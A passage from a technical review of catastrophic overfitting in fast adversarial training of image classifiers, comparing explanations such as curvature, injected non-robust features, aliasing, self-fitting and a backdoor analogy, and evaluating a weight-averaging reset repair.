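| FGSM with random start | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| SSAT, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD with two steps | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD with seven steps | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

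SSAT prevented the collapse, and the AutoAttack results indicate that its robustness was real, but its advantage over two-step PGD training is small. It took 13% less time and scored about two points lower under attack, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The extra tests require only forward passes, which use less memory than passes that also compute gradients. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSAT reached 7.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 10.3% for two-step PGD training and 0.0% for random-start FGSM.

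All the robust accuracies in the table are low for this budget, probably because of robust overfitting. SSAT reached nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD on its training images but only about a third of that on test images. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later found that SSAT still avoided collapse with a larger training budget but was less robust than the paper's new method.

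### A collapse without a distorted boundary

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained on a single step of DeepFool, an attack that adapts its step length to each image. Training worked at ε = 6/255 but collapsed at 8/255, which suggests that a fixed step length is not the root of the problem.

After the collapse, DeepFool produced shorter perturbations, too short to fool the network, even though the images were now closer to the true decision boundary. Unlike a network that had collapsed under FGSM, this one had no new boundary along the attack direction, and long perturbations still did more harm than short ones.

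DeepFool probably stops before the decision boundary because of how it calculates its step. It estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the network's margin of confidence by the slope of that margin, so a margin of 1 and a slope of 4 give an estimated distance of 0.25. If the margin falls steeply at first and then levels off, the boundary is further away than this estimate. FGSM instead overshoots a peak in the loss, but both attacks rely on a linear approximation that is no longer accurate.

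Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the shrinking perturbations also explain why the DeepFool collapse was slower, since FGSM keeps taking full-length steps. Catastrophic overfitting can happen without a distorted boundary, so the failure of the linear approximation is the more general explanation.

### What local linearity leaves unexplained

Once the approximation starts to fail, training can worsen the failure. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, studied training images whose loss goes down when the attack is supposed to raise it. The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example if the change in loss is altered slightly to 4d(0.9 − d), because the full step then lowers the loss by 0.4.

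In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start at ε = 16/255 had a few of these abnormal examples before the collapse, and the loss around them was more curved than around other images. Their number rose 19-fold when the collapse began in epoch 9, and an epoch later it was about 66 times its earlier level. Within epoch 9, PGD accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates.

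Lin and colleagues argue that training on abnormal examples, where the attack has failed, increases the curvature, which in turn produces more abnormal examples. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on them therefore speeds up the collapse, but something else must start it.

Linearity and robustness may also be less closely linked than the ResNet results suggest. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2021) trained a small five-layer network with FGSM at ε = 16/255. Its robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Robustness later declined but then recovered, although alignment was almost zero by then. When they added a penalty that kept alignment high, robustness did not decline. High linearity seems to be enough to prevent the failure but not strictly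 necessary. The evidence is limited, since the network was much weaker than a ResNet and they tested it on only 1,000 images.

Local curvature explains why the single-step attack fails, but not why the network becomes curved. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli said in 2021 that this question remained open, and *SORA* still described the mechanism as poorly understood in 2026. Random initial weights give the network a nearly linear loss at the start of both FGSM and PGD training, yet at the same budget only FGSM training ends in a sudden loss of alignment. The existence of a solution with low training loss and no robustness does not explain why training moves towards it, or why it often does so only after many epochs of apparent success.

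## What pushes the network into this state?

To explain the collapse, we need to know how a curved loss benefits a network trained with a one-step attack. Researchers have looked for the answer in the images, in label information that the attack carries, and in the way networks shrink images internally. Most tested their idea by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the collapse went away. This test is not decisive, because changes as different as dropout and extra attack steps can also prevent collapse. The evidence is stronger when adding the supposed cause makes a stable run collapse.

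### Adding an easy clue to the images

In this literature, a feature is any pattern in an image that helps predict its class. A feature is robust if it still indicates the right class after an attacker uses the full perturbation budget, and non-robust if the attacker can erase or reverse it. Networks readily learn non-robust features in ordinary training, while robust ones are harder to learn. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets a network drop robust features and return to the easier-to-learn non-robust ones.

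Nobody can list the robust and non-robust features of real photographs, so they added a feature of their own to every training and test image:

new image = x + β · v(y)

Each class y has its own pattern v(y), whose entries are all +1 or −1. Adding the pattern to an image shifts every pixel value up or down by β, the pattern's strength. The patterns are built from broad, low-frequency waves, which overlap with the content of natural images.

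A simplified case with two classes shows why the pattern's strength, β, matters. Let the pattern be u for one class and −u for the other, where u has Euclidean length 1. A linear classifier can predict the label from the sign of u · (new image), which equals u·x + β for the first class. If the original image's contribution, u·x, lies between −γ and γ, this score is at least β − γ. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε lowers the score by at most ε, so the classifier is guaranteed to be robust only up to ε = β − γ. With β = 8 and γ = 3, it classifies every clean image correctly but is guaranteed to be robust only up to ε = 5. At a budget of 6, the network also needs information from the original image.

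The main experiment used FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18. At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on β:

- When β was well below ε, the network made little use of the patterns, and its accuracy stayed close to that on the original data.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD-50-10 fell to zero.
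- When β was well above ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. Clean accuracy reached 100% and robust accuracy was high.

At ε = 2/255 the patterns did not cause a collapse, and at 8/255 training collapsed for most values of β, as it does on the original data. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class version of ImageNet), in a wider network, and with randomly generated patterns. When the Euclidean length of perturbations was limited instead, the patterns caused a collapse at a limit of 1.5 but not at 1.

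### What the network learns and forgets

To find out which information the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained them with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 and tested them on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set: one with the correct patterns, one with no patterns, and one with shuffled patterns, so that every image of a cat, for example, carried the pattern of another class.

After standard training, the network had learned only the patterns, so it was almost perfect with the correct ones, no better than guessing without them, and close to 0% with shuffled ones. The PGD-trained network did best with the correct patterns but still beat guessing on the other two sets, so it used both the patterns and the content of the photographs. The FGSM-trained network resembled the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and its accuracies on the unpatterned and shuffled sets dropped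 towards those of the standard-trained network.

A further test confirmed that the network had lost information about the photographs. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the original CIFAR-10 classes from the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The classifiers' accuracy kept rising during PGD training. During FGSM training, it rose at a similar rate at first but fell after the collapse.

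### Why the curvature rises

In the same experiments, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked curvature in input space, which is how quickly the loss gradient changes as the image changes. For each of 100 training images, they estimated the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

Curvature rose steeply in the early epochs of both FGSM and PGD training. Under PGD it levelled off around epoch 8, while under FGSM it rose sharply and ended about 100 times higher. The proposed explanation is that a network needs a more non-linear function to combine the easy patterns with the harder image features. PGD can still find the high points of a moderately curved loss, so training on its examples limits the curvature. Once the loss is too curved for FGSM to find its high points, training no longer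 rewards the harder features, and the network can rely on the patterns alone.

The researchers ran a control experiment to test whether this need to combine features drives the curvature. Before adding the patterns, they removed the part of each photograph that overlapped with them, which makes γ zero in the two-class example. The patterns were as easy to learn as before, but the network no longer had to combine them with the photograph to be robust. None of the tested combinations of β and ε led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both kinds of training.

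This control shows that an easy clue was not enough to cause the collapse, because the clue also had to interact with the rest of the image. The control removed some of the photographs' own content, but along only ten of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can vary.

On ImageNet-100 at ε = 4/255, PGD with 50 steps failed to find adversarial examples after the induced collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the curvature had become extreme enough to make PGD fail as well. Their PGD and AutoAttack results agreed on the other datasets they checked. A PGD check during training could therefore miss a collapse, although this evidence comes from altered images.

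### High frequencies and aliasing

Removing features from ordinary images tests the shortcut account more directly than adding artificial features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the high-frequency content (the finest detail) out of the CIFAR-10 images and trained on what remained.

| Training | Clean, original images | Robust, original images | Clean, filtered images | Robust, filtered images |
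|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 47.0% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 80.9% | 50.6% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.0% | 29.2% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

Removing a few of the highest frequencies was enough to prevent the collapse at a budget of 8/255, but no amount of filtering prevented it at 16/255. The researchers conjecture that coarser features, which are robust at 8/255, become non-robust at 16/255 and take over the same role. This is plausible, but they did not identify those features. The filtering result therefore supports the shortcut account at 8/255, but the account remains untested at 16/255.

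In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) had already linked high frequencies to the collapse, but they blamed the network's design. Image classifiers repeatedly shrink their internal feature maps, often by keeping every second value in each direction. A row of values that alternates 1, −1, 1, −1 then becomes 1, 1, so a fine pattern looks like a uniform area. This effect, called aliasing, could let tiny pixel-level perturbations pass for large-scale structure in the image.

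Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased when FGSM training collapsed, which is only a correlation. They then intervened by changing how the network shrinks its feature maps. Their method converts each map into its component frequencies, deletes those that the smaller map cannot represent, and converts the rest back. When it halves the map's width and height, it keeps only waves longer than four pixels. The table shows FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

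| How the network shrinks its maps | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 90.81% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Blurring first | 86.24% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Wavelet filtering | 85.02% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | 84.81% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

Blurring weakens high frequencies but doesn't remove them, so its failure is consistent with the aliasing explanation. The new method also prevented collapse in a much wider network, where it reached 38.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. It increased training time by about a quarter.

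An experiment by Grabinski and colleagues weakens the case that aliasing causes the collapse. They added a conventionally downsampled, aliased copy of each feature map to the filtered one, and accuracy under PGD hardly changed, at 38.30%. Adding only the high frequencies, also downsampled without protection against aliasing, gave 38.02%. If aliased signals were enough to start a collapse, these networks should have been at risk. However, they could still rely on the filtered copy, so aliasing may contribute when no such copy exists.

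Unlike the other accounts, the aliasing account implies that a network with alias-free downsampling should avoid catastrophic overfitting at any perturbation budget. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment to test this and obtained 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 0.0% at 16/255. Aliasing therefore cannot be the general cause, although reducing it helps at the usual budget of 8/255.

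### Self-fitting

He, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the network learns to identify the true label from the perturbation instead of the image. They called this self-fitting, because the network recognises a signal that its own gradients produced. Kurakin and colleagues had explained label leaking in much the same way.

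Their best argument comes from a collapsed CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 75.9% of clean images but 99.3% of FGSM images. The perturbations must have been helping the network classify the images, because the two figures should have been similar if the perturbations had merely stopped doing harm.

He and colleagues tested this by giving each image a random label, computing the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checking how often the network then predicted it. With ten classes, a normal network should do so at most 10% of the time. After the collapse, the rate reached about 40% for a network trained at ε = 8/255 and more than 90% for one trained at 16/255. In one example at 16/255, short steps along the perturbation still fooled the network, but steps close to the full length made it predict whichever class they had used to compute the perturbation.

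The test intervenes on the label and confirms a prediction that the curvature account does not make. It shows how a collapsed network classifies attacked images, but not what made it collapse. The rate rose gradually after robustness had gone, so self-fitting may be a consequence of the collapse. Kurakin and colleagues' main model is also a counterexample, since its training attack did not use the true label, yet it had almost no resistance to multi-step attacks.

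He et al. located the signal by measuring how much the output of each of the 64 first-layer channels varied and disabling the most variable one. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, the same operation lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. However, disabling the channel did not make the collapsed network robust to PGD. When training resumed without it, PGD robustness returned for some epochs and then collapsed again. The channel therefore carries the shortcut, but training still pushes the network to form one after the channel is removed.

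Two further experiments at ε = 16/255 show that multi-step attacks can create this pressure too. In the first, He and colleagues used seven PGD steps to find a starting point for the FGSM step, and training still collapsed eventually. In the second, they trained with ordinary multi-step PGD but used step sizes of 12/255 or more. Training also collapsed, and adding more steps did not help. The second result fits both explanations, because large steps may give the network a stronger signal to detect, as self-fitting suggests, but they also jump over peaks in a curved loss.

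### Sensitive channels and large weights

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, also traced the failure to particular parts of the network. They compared the network's internal responses to clean and attacked images. After a collapse, the same few channels responded very differently to the two across different images. Disabling these channels reduced clean accuracy less than disabling the same number of high-variance channels, so variance seems to be an imprecise way to find them.

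Zhao and colleagues then tried both reducing and enlarging the difference in responses. At ε = 12/255, where training normally collapsed, a strong enough penalty on the difference prevented the collapse, though it worked at only one of the five places in the network where they applied it. At 8/255, where training was stable, enlarging the difference in a few channels caused a collapse. This is better evidence than prevention alone, but training a network to respond strongly to the attack comes close to building the collapsed state directly, and it does not explain why normal training would produce that response.

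In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) pointed to unusually large weights in the early layers, which they described as pseudo-robust shortcuts. In a network that had collapsed at 16/255, they set the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers to zero. FGSM accuracy dropped by 22 points, and PGD accuracy rose to only 2.65%. Removing small weights had almost no effect, and removing large ones from the last layers did less than removing them from the first. The experiment links large early weights to FGSM accuracy, but it only weakly supports the claim that these weights cause the collapse, because 2.65% is still well below the 10% expected from guessing.

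### Loss of features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue that networks need features shared by several classes to be robust, and that they lose these features when they overfit. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from cats and birds, though not from each other. Most of their work concerns robust overfitting rather than catastrophic overfitting.

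The measure of sharing is based on how much each feature in the second-to-last layer contributes to a class's score on attacked images. The cosine between two classes' lists of contributions measures their similarity, and sharing is the sum of the positive cosines over all ordered pairs of different classes. For CIFAR-10, this sum ranges from 0 to 90. In multi-step training at ε = 8/255, it fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. After catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, the sum was 2.1.

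For catastrophic overfitting, this evidence is only correlational, and the loss of robustness could explain it by itself. Networks given only standard training also score much lower than adversarially trained ones, so a network that loses its robustness may score low whatever caused the loss.

Wei and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why shared features disappear. In their simplified three-class model, a shared feature raises the scores of the wrong classes as well as the right one, which an attacker can exploit. Above a certain budget, minimising the training loss gives shared features a weight of zero, even though a positive weight would improve robust accuracy. They assume an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, so the result applies at least as well to PGD training and cannot explain why a sudden collapse is typical of single-step training.

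Soft labels, which spread some probability over other classes, preserve shared features in the model and reduced robust overfitting in the experiments. A distinctive prediction of the account is therefore that they should also delay catastrophic overfitting, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

### Collapse as a weak backdoor

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to that class. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding such patterns to every training image without changing the labels. The network learns the patterns instead of the images, so it fails on clean ones.

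In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the collapse as a weak form of unlearnable data, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. They argue that a collapsed network remains fairly accurate on clean images because the trigger is weak. Their interpretation adds to self-fitting the more specific claim that part of the perturbation is the same for all images of a class.

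To test the claim, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and rewarded the network when individual perturbations differed from their class average. This prevented the collapse, as did two remedies adapted from work on backdoors, described below. The table gives the results at the end of training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
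|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With the penalty on class-wide patterns | 73.34% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| With an epoch of clean training after collapse | 73.79% | 21.75% | 15.11% |
| With the constraint on outlying weights | 74.84% | 22.70% | 15.70% |

All three interventions work, but their results are so similar that they reveal little about the mechanism. Each may simply keep the network out of the collapsed state, after which FGSM training produces the results.

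Some of Zhao and colleagues' measurements also fit poorly with the idea of class-wide triggers. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in the stable network but overlapped completely in the collapsed one, although a trigger that identifies the class should keep them apart. The researchers explain the overlap by saying that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, whereas a simple trigger would make them more alike.

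#### Repairs borrowed from backdoor defences

Defenders often remove a backdoor by briefly retraining the network on clean data. Zhao and colleagues tried this after a collapse, training for one epoch on clean images before resuming adversarial training. Retraining all the layers gave stable results in all three runs. Resetting the first few layers before retraining also worked when the retraining included the rest of the network. Retraining only the first few layers failed in all three runs, which is surprising if the shortcut lies mainly in the early layers.

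Zhao and colleagues note that the collapse tends to return after these repairs, because adversarial training continues with the same attack that caused it. Defending against a backdoor is easier because the network has already finished training and nobody adds more triggers afterwards.

For a lasting remedy, they looked at the weights. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer, so they added a penalty for each weight w in the convolutional layers:

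penalty = exp( |w − m| / m − 10 ) × |w − m|

Here m is the average absolute weight in the layer, and the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the exponential, the penalty mainly affects weights far from m. The first factor is about 0.007 when w differs from m by 5m, which makes the penalty negligible, but it rises to 7.4 when the difference is 12m.

The selectivity appears to matter, because ordinary weight regularisation, which shrinks all weights, did not prevent the collapse. Cutting outlying weights back to a limit helped, but training was unstable and could collapse again. The constraint kept all three runs stable in the comparison above. It also worked with a stronger form of FGSM training that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, reaching 22.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 22.40% from the group's 2024 penalty on internal responses.

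#### A test on unlearnable data

If collapse and unlearnable data share a mechanism, a remedy for one should help with the other. None of the rival accounts implies this. Zhao and colleagues tested it by applying the weight constraint to standard training on CIFAR-10 images with class-wide unlearnable patterns.

| Strength of the patterns | Clean accuracy, standard training | With the weight constraint | With adversarial training |
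|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

At the two lower strengths, the constraint worked as well as adversarial training and took less than half the time. This is the best evidence for the backdoor account because it confirms a prediction about a problem the constraint wasn't designed for. At 8/255, the constraint was much less effective. Zhao and colleagues explain that a network can learn a strong pattern without outlying weights. If so, outlying weights are one way to exploit an easy signal, but the network doesn't need them to do so.

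### Does an induced collapse explain a natural one?

The injected patterns show that a feature of the data can make FGSM training collapse at a budget where it is otherwise safe, but not that natural images contain features with the same effect. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are confident that features are the main cause in general. They point out that curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 follows the same course, rising early under both kinds of training but exploding only under FGSM. Methods that prevent natural collapse also prevent the induced kind, although some need stronger settings.

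However, similar symptoms can have different causes. PGD failed to detect the collapse on ImageNet-100 with injected patterns, whereas a short PGD attack normally exposes a natural collapse. The artificial patterns also match the labels perfectly, which few natural features do. The researchers proved that there are classification tasks where a simple linear rule handles clean data but robustness requires a complicated non-linear one. Experiments would have to determine whether classifying photographs is such a task.

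The low-pass experiment comes closest to answering the question, since it changed only what was already in the images. It is good evidence that high-frequency features contribute to the collapse at 8/255. To extend this to 16/255, someone would have to find the coarser features that take over and show that removing them prevents the collapse. A shortcut should also offer some advantage, but the collapsed weights in Pan's experiments did not give a lower training loss, which is a difficulty for all the shortcut accounts.

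The backdoor explanation lacks the corresponding test. Zhao and colleagues showed that discouraging class-wide patterns prevents a collapse, but they left the reverse experiment to future work: extracting those patterns from a collapsed network and using them to make a healthy one fail. If the healthy network failed, that would show that the patterns can cause a collapse. If it didn't, that would suggest that they are only a by-product.

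## What changes in the weights, and can a collapsing run be repaired?

A collapsed network may still be close to the robust network it was shortly before. If so, a researcher could move its weights back and continue training, instead of stopping early and losing the rest of the schedule. Pan tracked the weights through a collapse and developed a repair that resets them to their running average. This rescued a run that otherwise failed, but there is little evidence yet that it works reliably.

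### Two sets of weights, saved every 100 batches

Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which training updates after each batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The average changes slowly. A hundred updates replace about 5% of it, and a full epoch of 383 updates replaces about 17%. Pan and Yao's benchmark already keeps such an average for every method, so saving it requires no change to training.

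Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout. The single-step attack also kept working on them, since the cosine between the attack's direction and a PGD direction stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, whereas it fell to zero for the current weights.

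These measurements depend on a correction to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using statistics collected during training. Those statistics do not suit the averaged weights, so Pan recomputed them from 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, the averaged network did no better than guessing.

Some images lost their robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The true class had led the best wrong class by less on these images all along, with a median lead of 1.02 compared with 1.62. In a second training run, the images became vulnerable in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

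### A nearly flat path for the training loss

Pan then measured what lies between the robust average and the current weights by moving in a straight line from one to the other:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Here α = 0 gives the average and α = 1 gives the current weights. Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, so 45% would drop to 10–14%. The fall became steep at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

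This suggests why FGSM training does not undo the damage. With learning rate η, gradient descent moves the weights along a direction v by −η(∇L · v) on average. If the loss hardly changes along v, this average movement is close to zero, and random differences between batches can move the weights along v without the gradient counteracting them. Pan therefore describes the collapse as drift rather than a move towards a better solution.

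The path may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over all ten classes. A perfect fit therefore still has a loss of about 1.44, while a network that assigns every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values.

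### Does the average resist the collapse, or only lag behind it?

Pan argues that averaging cancels out the drift, assuming that the drift has no preferred direction. Pan claims that the squared size of the drift grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while the squared size of its average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Pan presents this and two related propositions informally. The two claims are inconsistent, because if random steps take the weights a squared distance that grows with T, the squared distance of their average over time also grows, at about a third of the rate.

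A simpler explanation is that the average reacts slowly. A hundred batches after a collapse starts, 95% of the average still comes from weights that predate it. The average should therefore collapse too if training continues long enough, and it often does. Pan examined the benchmark's published curves and found 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them, but not within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed 1 to 29 epochs later in all nine runs that Pan could check.

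*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) had already shown that averaging alone does not protect a run. An ordinary weight average of random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 finished with 0.0% robust accuracy. The remedy was to stop updating the average whenever accuracy on the attacked images came too close to accuracy on the clean ones, a sign of a weak attack. This selective average reached 46.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The result fits the slow-reaction explanation, because the average stayed robust when it excluded weights from after the attack had failed.

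### How much warning is there?

When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness dropped. That is less than an epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss the decline. Two statistical warning signs computed from epoch-level curves appeared before only 3 of the 11 collapses. A wide gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better a warning, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

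Finding a PGD direction takes several extra passes through the network. *SORA* proposes a measure that needs less computation, called PertAlign, which is the cosine between the input gradient used to compute the attack and the input gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes the first gradient, and extending the weight update's backward pass by one layer gives the second. In *SORA*'s test, however, PertAlign gave only about 50 batches of warning.

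A short PGD attack, used to save time, can make robustness seem to improve at this stage when it is collapsing. In Pan's run, accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. Three such steps move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from the starting point, which is less than the budget, and misleading gradients can make a short attack stall.

### The repair, step by step

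The repair needs a weight average that stays robust, which plain FGSM training does not reliably provide. Pan therefore designed a base method for that purpose, with the loss

L = cross-entropy on clean images + (γ / B) · ‖Z_c − Z_a‖* + m · ‖z_c − z_a‖²

The vectors z_c and z_a are the network's output scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and Z_c and Z_a collect these scores for a batch of B images. Only the first term uses the labels, and it applies them only to the clean images. The other two terms make the network's scores for the attacked images similar to those for the clean ones. The middle term compares the scores across the whole batch using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), and the last term compares them image by image. The strengths γ and m rise during training, up to 4.0 and 2.5 on CIFAR-10.

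A training run then works as follows:

1. For each batch, add random noise of half the budget, take one FGSM step and clip the result to the budget.
2. Update the weights using the loss above, then update their average.
3. After each epoch, measure the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images and record the best value so far.
4. If accuracy is more than 8 points below that best value, replace the current weights with the average. Allow at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.
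5. At the end, keep the weights with the best validation accuracy.

For example, if the best accuracy so far is 55%, a fall to 46% causes a reset but a fall to 48% does not. Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, but fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse.

The resets add no computation because the benchmark already measures validation accuracy to choose a checkpoint, but the base method needs three forward passes per update instead of FGSM's two. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

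### What makes the repair work?

Pan varied the timing of the reset on one CIFAR-10 seed that collapses without it.

| When the weights return to their average | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| After a drop of more than 8 points | 50.61% |
| After a drop of more than 10 points | 7.94% |
| At epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |

The reset at a fixed epoch worked almost as well as the one based on detection, so the run recovers because it returns to the average. Detection is still necessary in practice because nobody knows in advance when a run will collapse. With the 10-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, and by then the collapse had affected the average too much for a safe reset.

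A threshold that is too low does much less harm, so it is better to err on the low side. At 3 points, Pan saw two to five unnecessary resets per run, but the networks still reached 49.9–50.5%.

Pan also tried pulling the weights gently towards the average whenever the two networks' outputs differed by more than a set amount. This worked in four of five runs. In the fifth, robustness declined slowly without the outputs differing enough to trigger the pull, and finished at 7.14%. A pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training, probably because it also held back useful changes to the weights.

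### How reliable is it?

Over four seeds on CIFAR-10, the repaired method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and never collapsed. The best earlier fast method in the benchmark scored 50.10%. Without resets, two of four runs of the base method collapsed to about 7.5% and the other two averaged 50.67%, so the resets do not make a healthy run more robust.

Four successful runs cannot establish that the method is safe. If it collapsed 53% of the time, all four runs would still succeed about 5% of the time, so the data do not rule out a rate that high. The comparison with the base method is also weak evidence. If the resets had no effect and two of the eight runs were bound to collapse, both would fall in the group without resets 21% of the time.

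The results for individual seeds weaken the case further. In one of the two collapses without resets, accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%, but validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high, at 59.2%, so the 8-point rule could not have detected the collapse. The corresponding run with resets finished at 50.40% without using any, so it must have avoided collapse by chance. Pan notes that even adding measurements during training changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. In the main experiment, only one of the four runs used any resets.

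The repair contributed nothing to the scores Pan reports on harder datasets, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, because no reset took place in those runs. The scores come from the base loss, and Pan had to lower its γ to 1.25 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for Tiny-ImageNet. With the CIFAR-10 value of 4.0, accuracy was 11.20% and 7.80%, respectively.

Plain FGSM training gained almost nothing from resets. It reached 38.34% with them, compared with 37.28% in the benchmark, which already uses weight averaging and checkpoint selection. When Pan removed the limits on resets, training reset 68 times in 100 epochs because the averaged weights themselves kept losing robustness. Pan argues that the weights drift in a consistent direction in plain FGSM training and pull the average along. However, Pan measured the flat path in plain FGSM training, where the assumption behind the repair does not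 hold, so the measurements only indirectly support the explanation of why the repair works on the base method.

### Switching to PGD for a few batches

Three older methods also act during training or directly on the weights. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes none of them, so these methods' scores can be compared only roughly with Pan's.

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) examined random-start FGSM runs that appeared never to collapse. Testing every 10 batches, they found that a successful run also lost its robustness suddenly but regained it within a few batches. Measuring once per epoch had hidden this. They concluded that random noise helps mainly because it lets the attack find a useful direction again. The noise was not enough for long training, since all 25 of their runs with a 100-epoch schedule collapsed before epoch 70.

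They therefore used a stronger attack to help the network recover. Every 20 batches, their method measures PGD accuracy on one batch of validation images. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 percentage points since the last check, the next 20 batches use ten-step PGD. Otherwise, training continues with random-start FGSM. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs.

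| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12.35 |
| With brief switches to PGD | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28.32 |
| The same for 70 epochs, then PGD only | 83.18% | 53.09% | 40.73 |
| PGD throughout | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166.45 |

Much of the method's gain over ordinary random-start training comes from being able to train for longer, which also explains most of the extra time. The best result came from training with the method first, at a reduced perturbation budget of 4/255, and then with PGD for fewer than ten epochs.

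The recovered networks were also robust to attacks other than the one used to repair them. Immediately after one recovery, accuracy was 39.41% under 50-step PGD and 38.68% under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Li and colleagues did not run the full suite.

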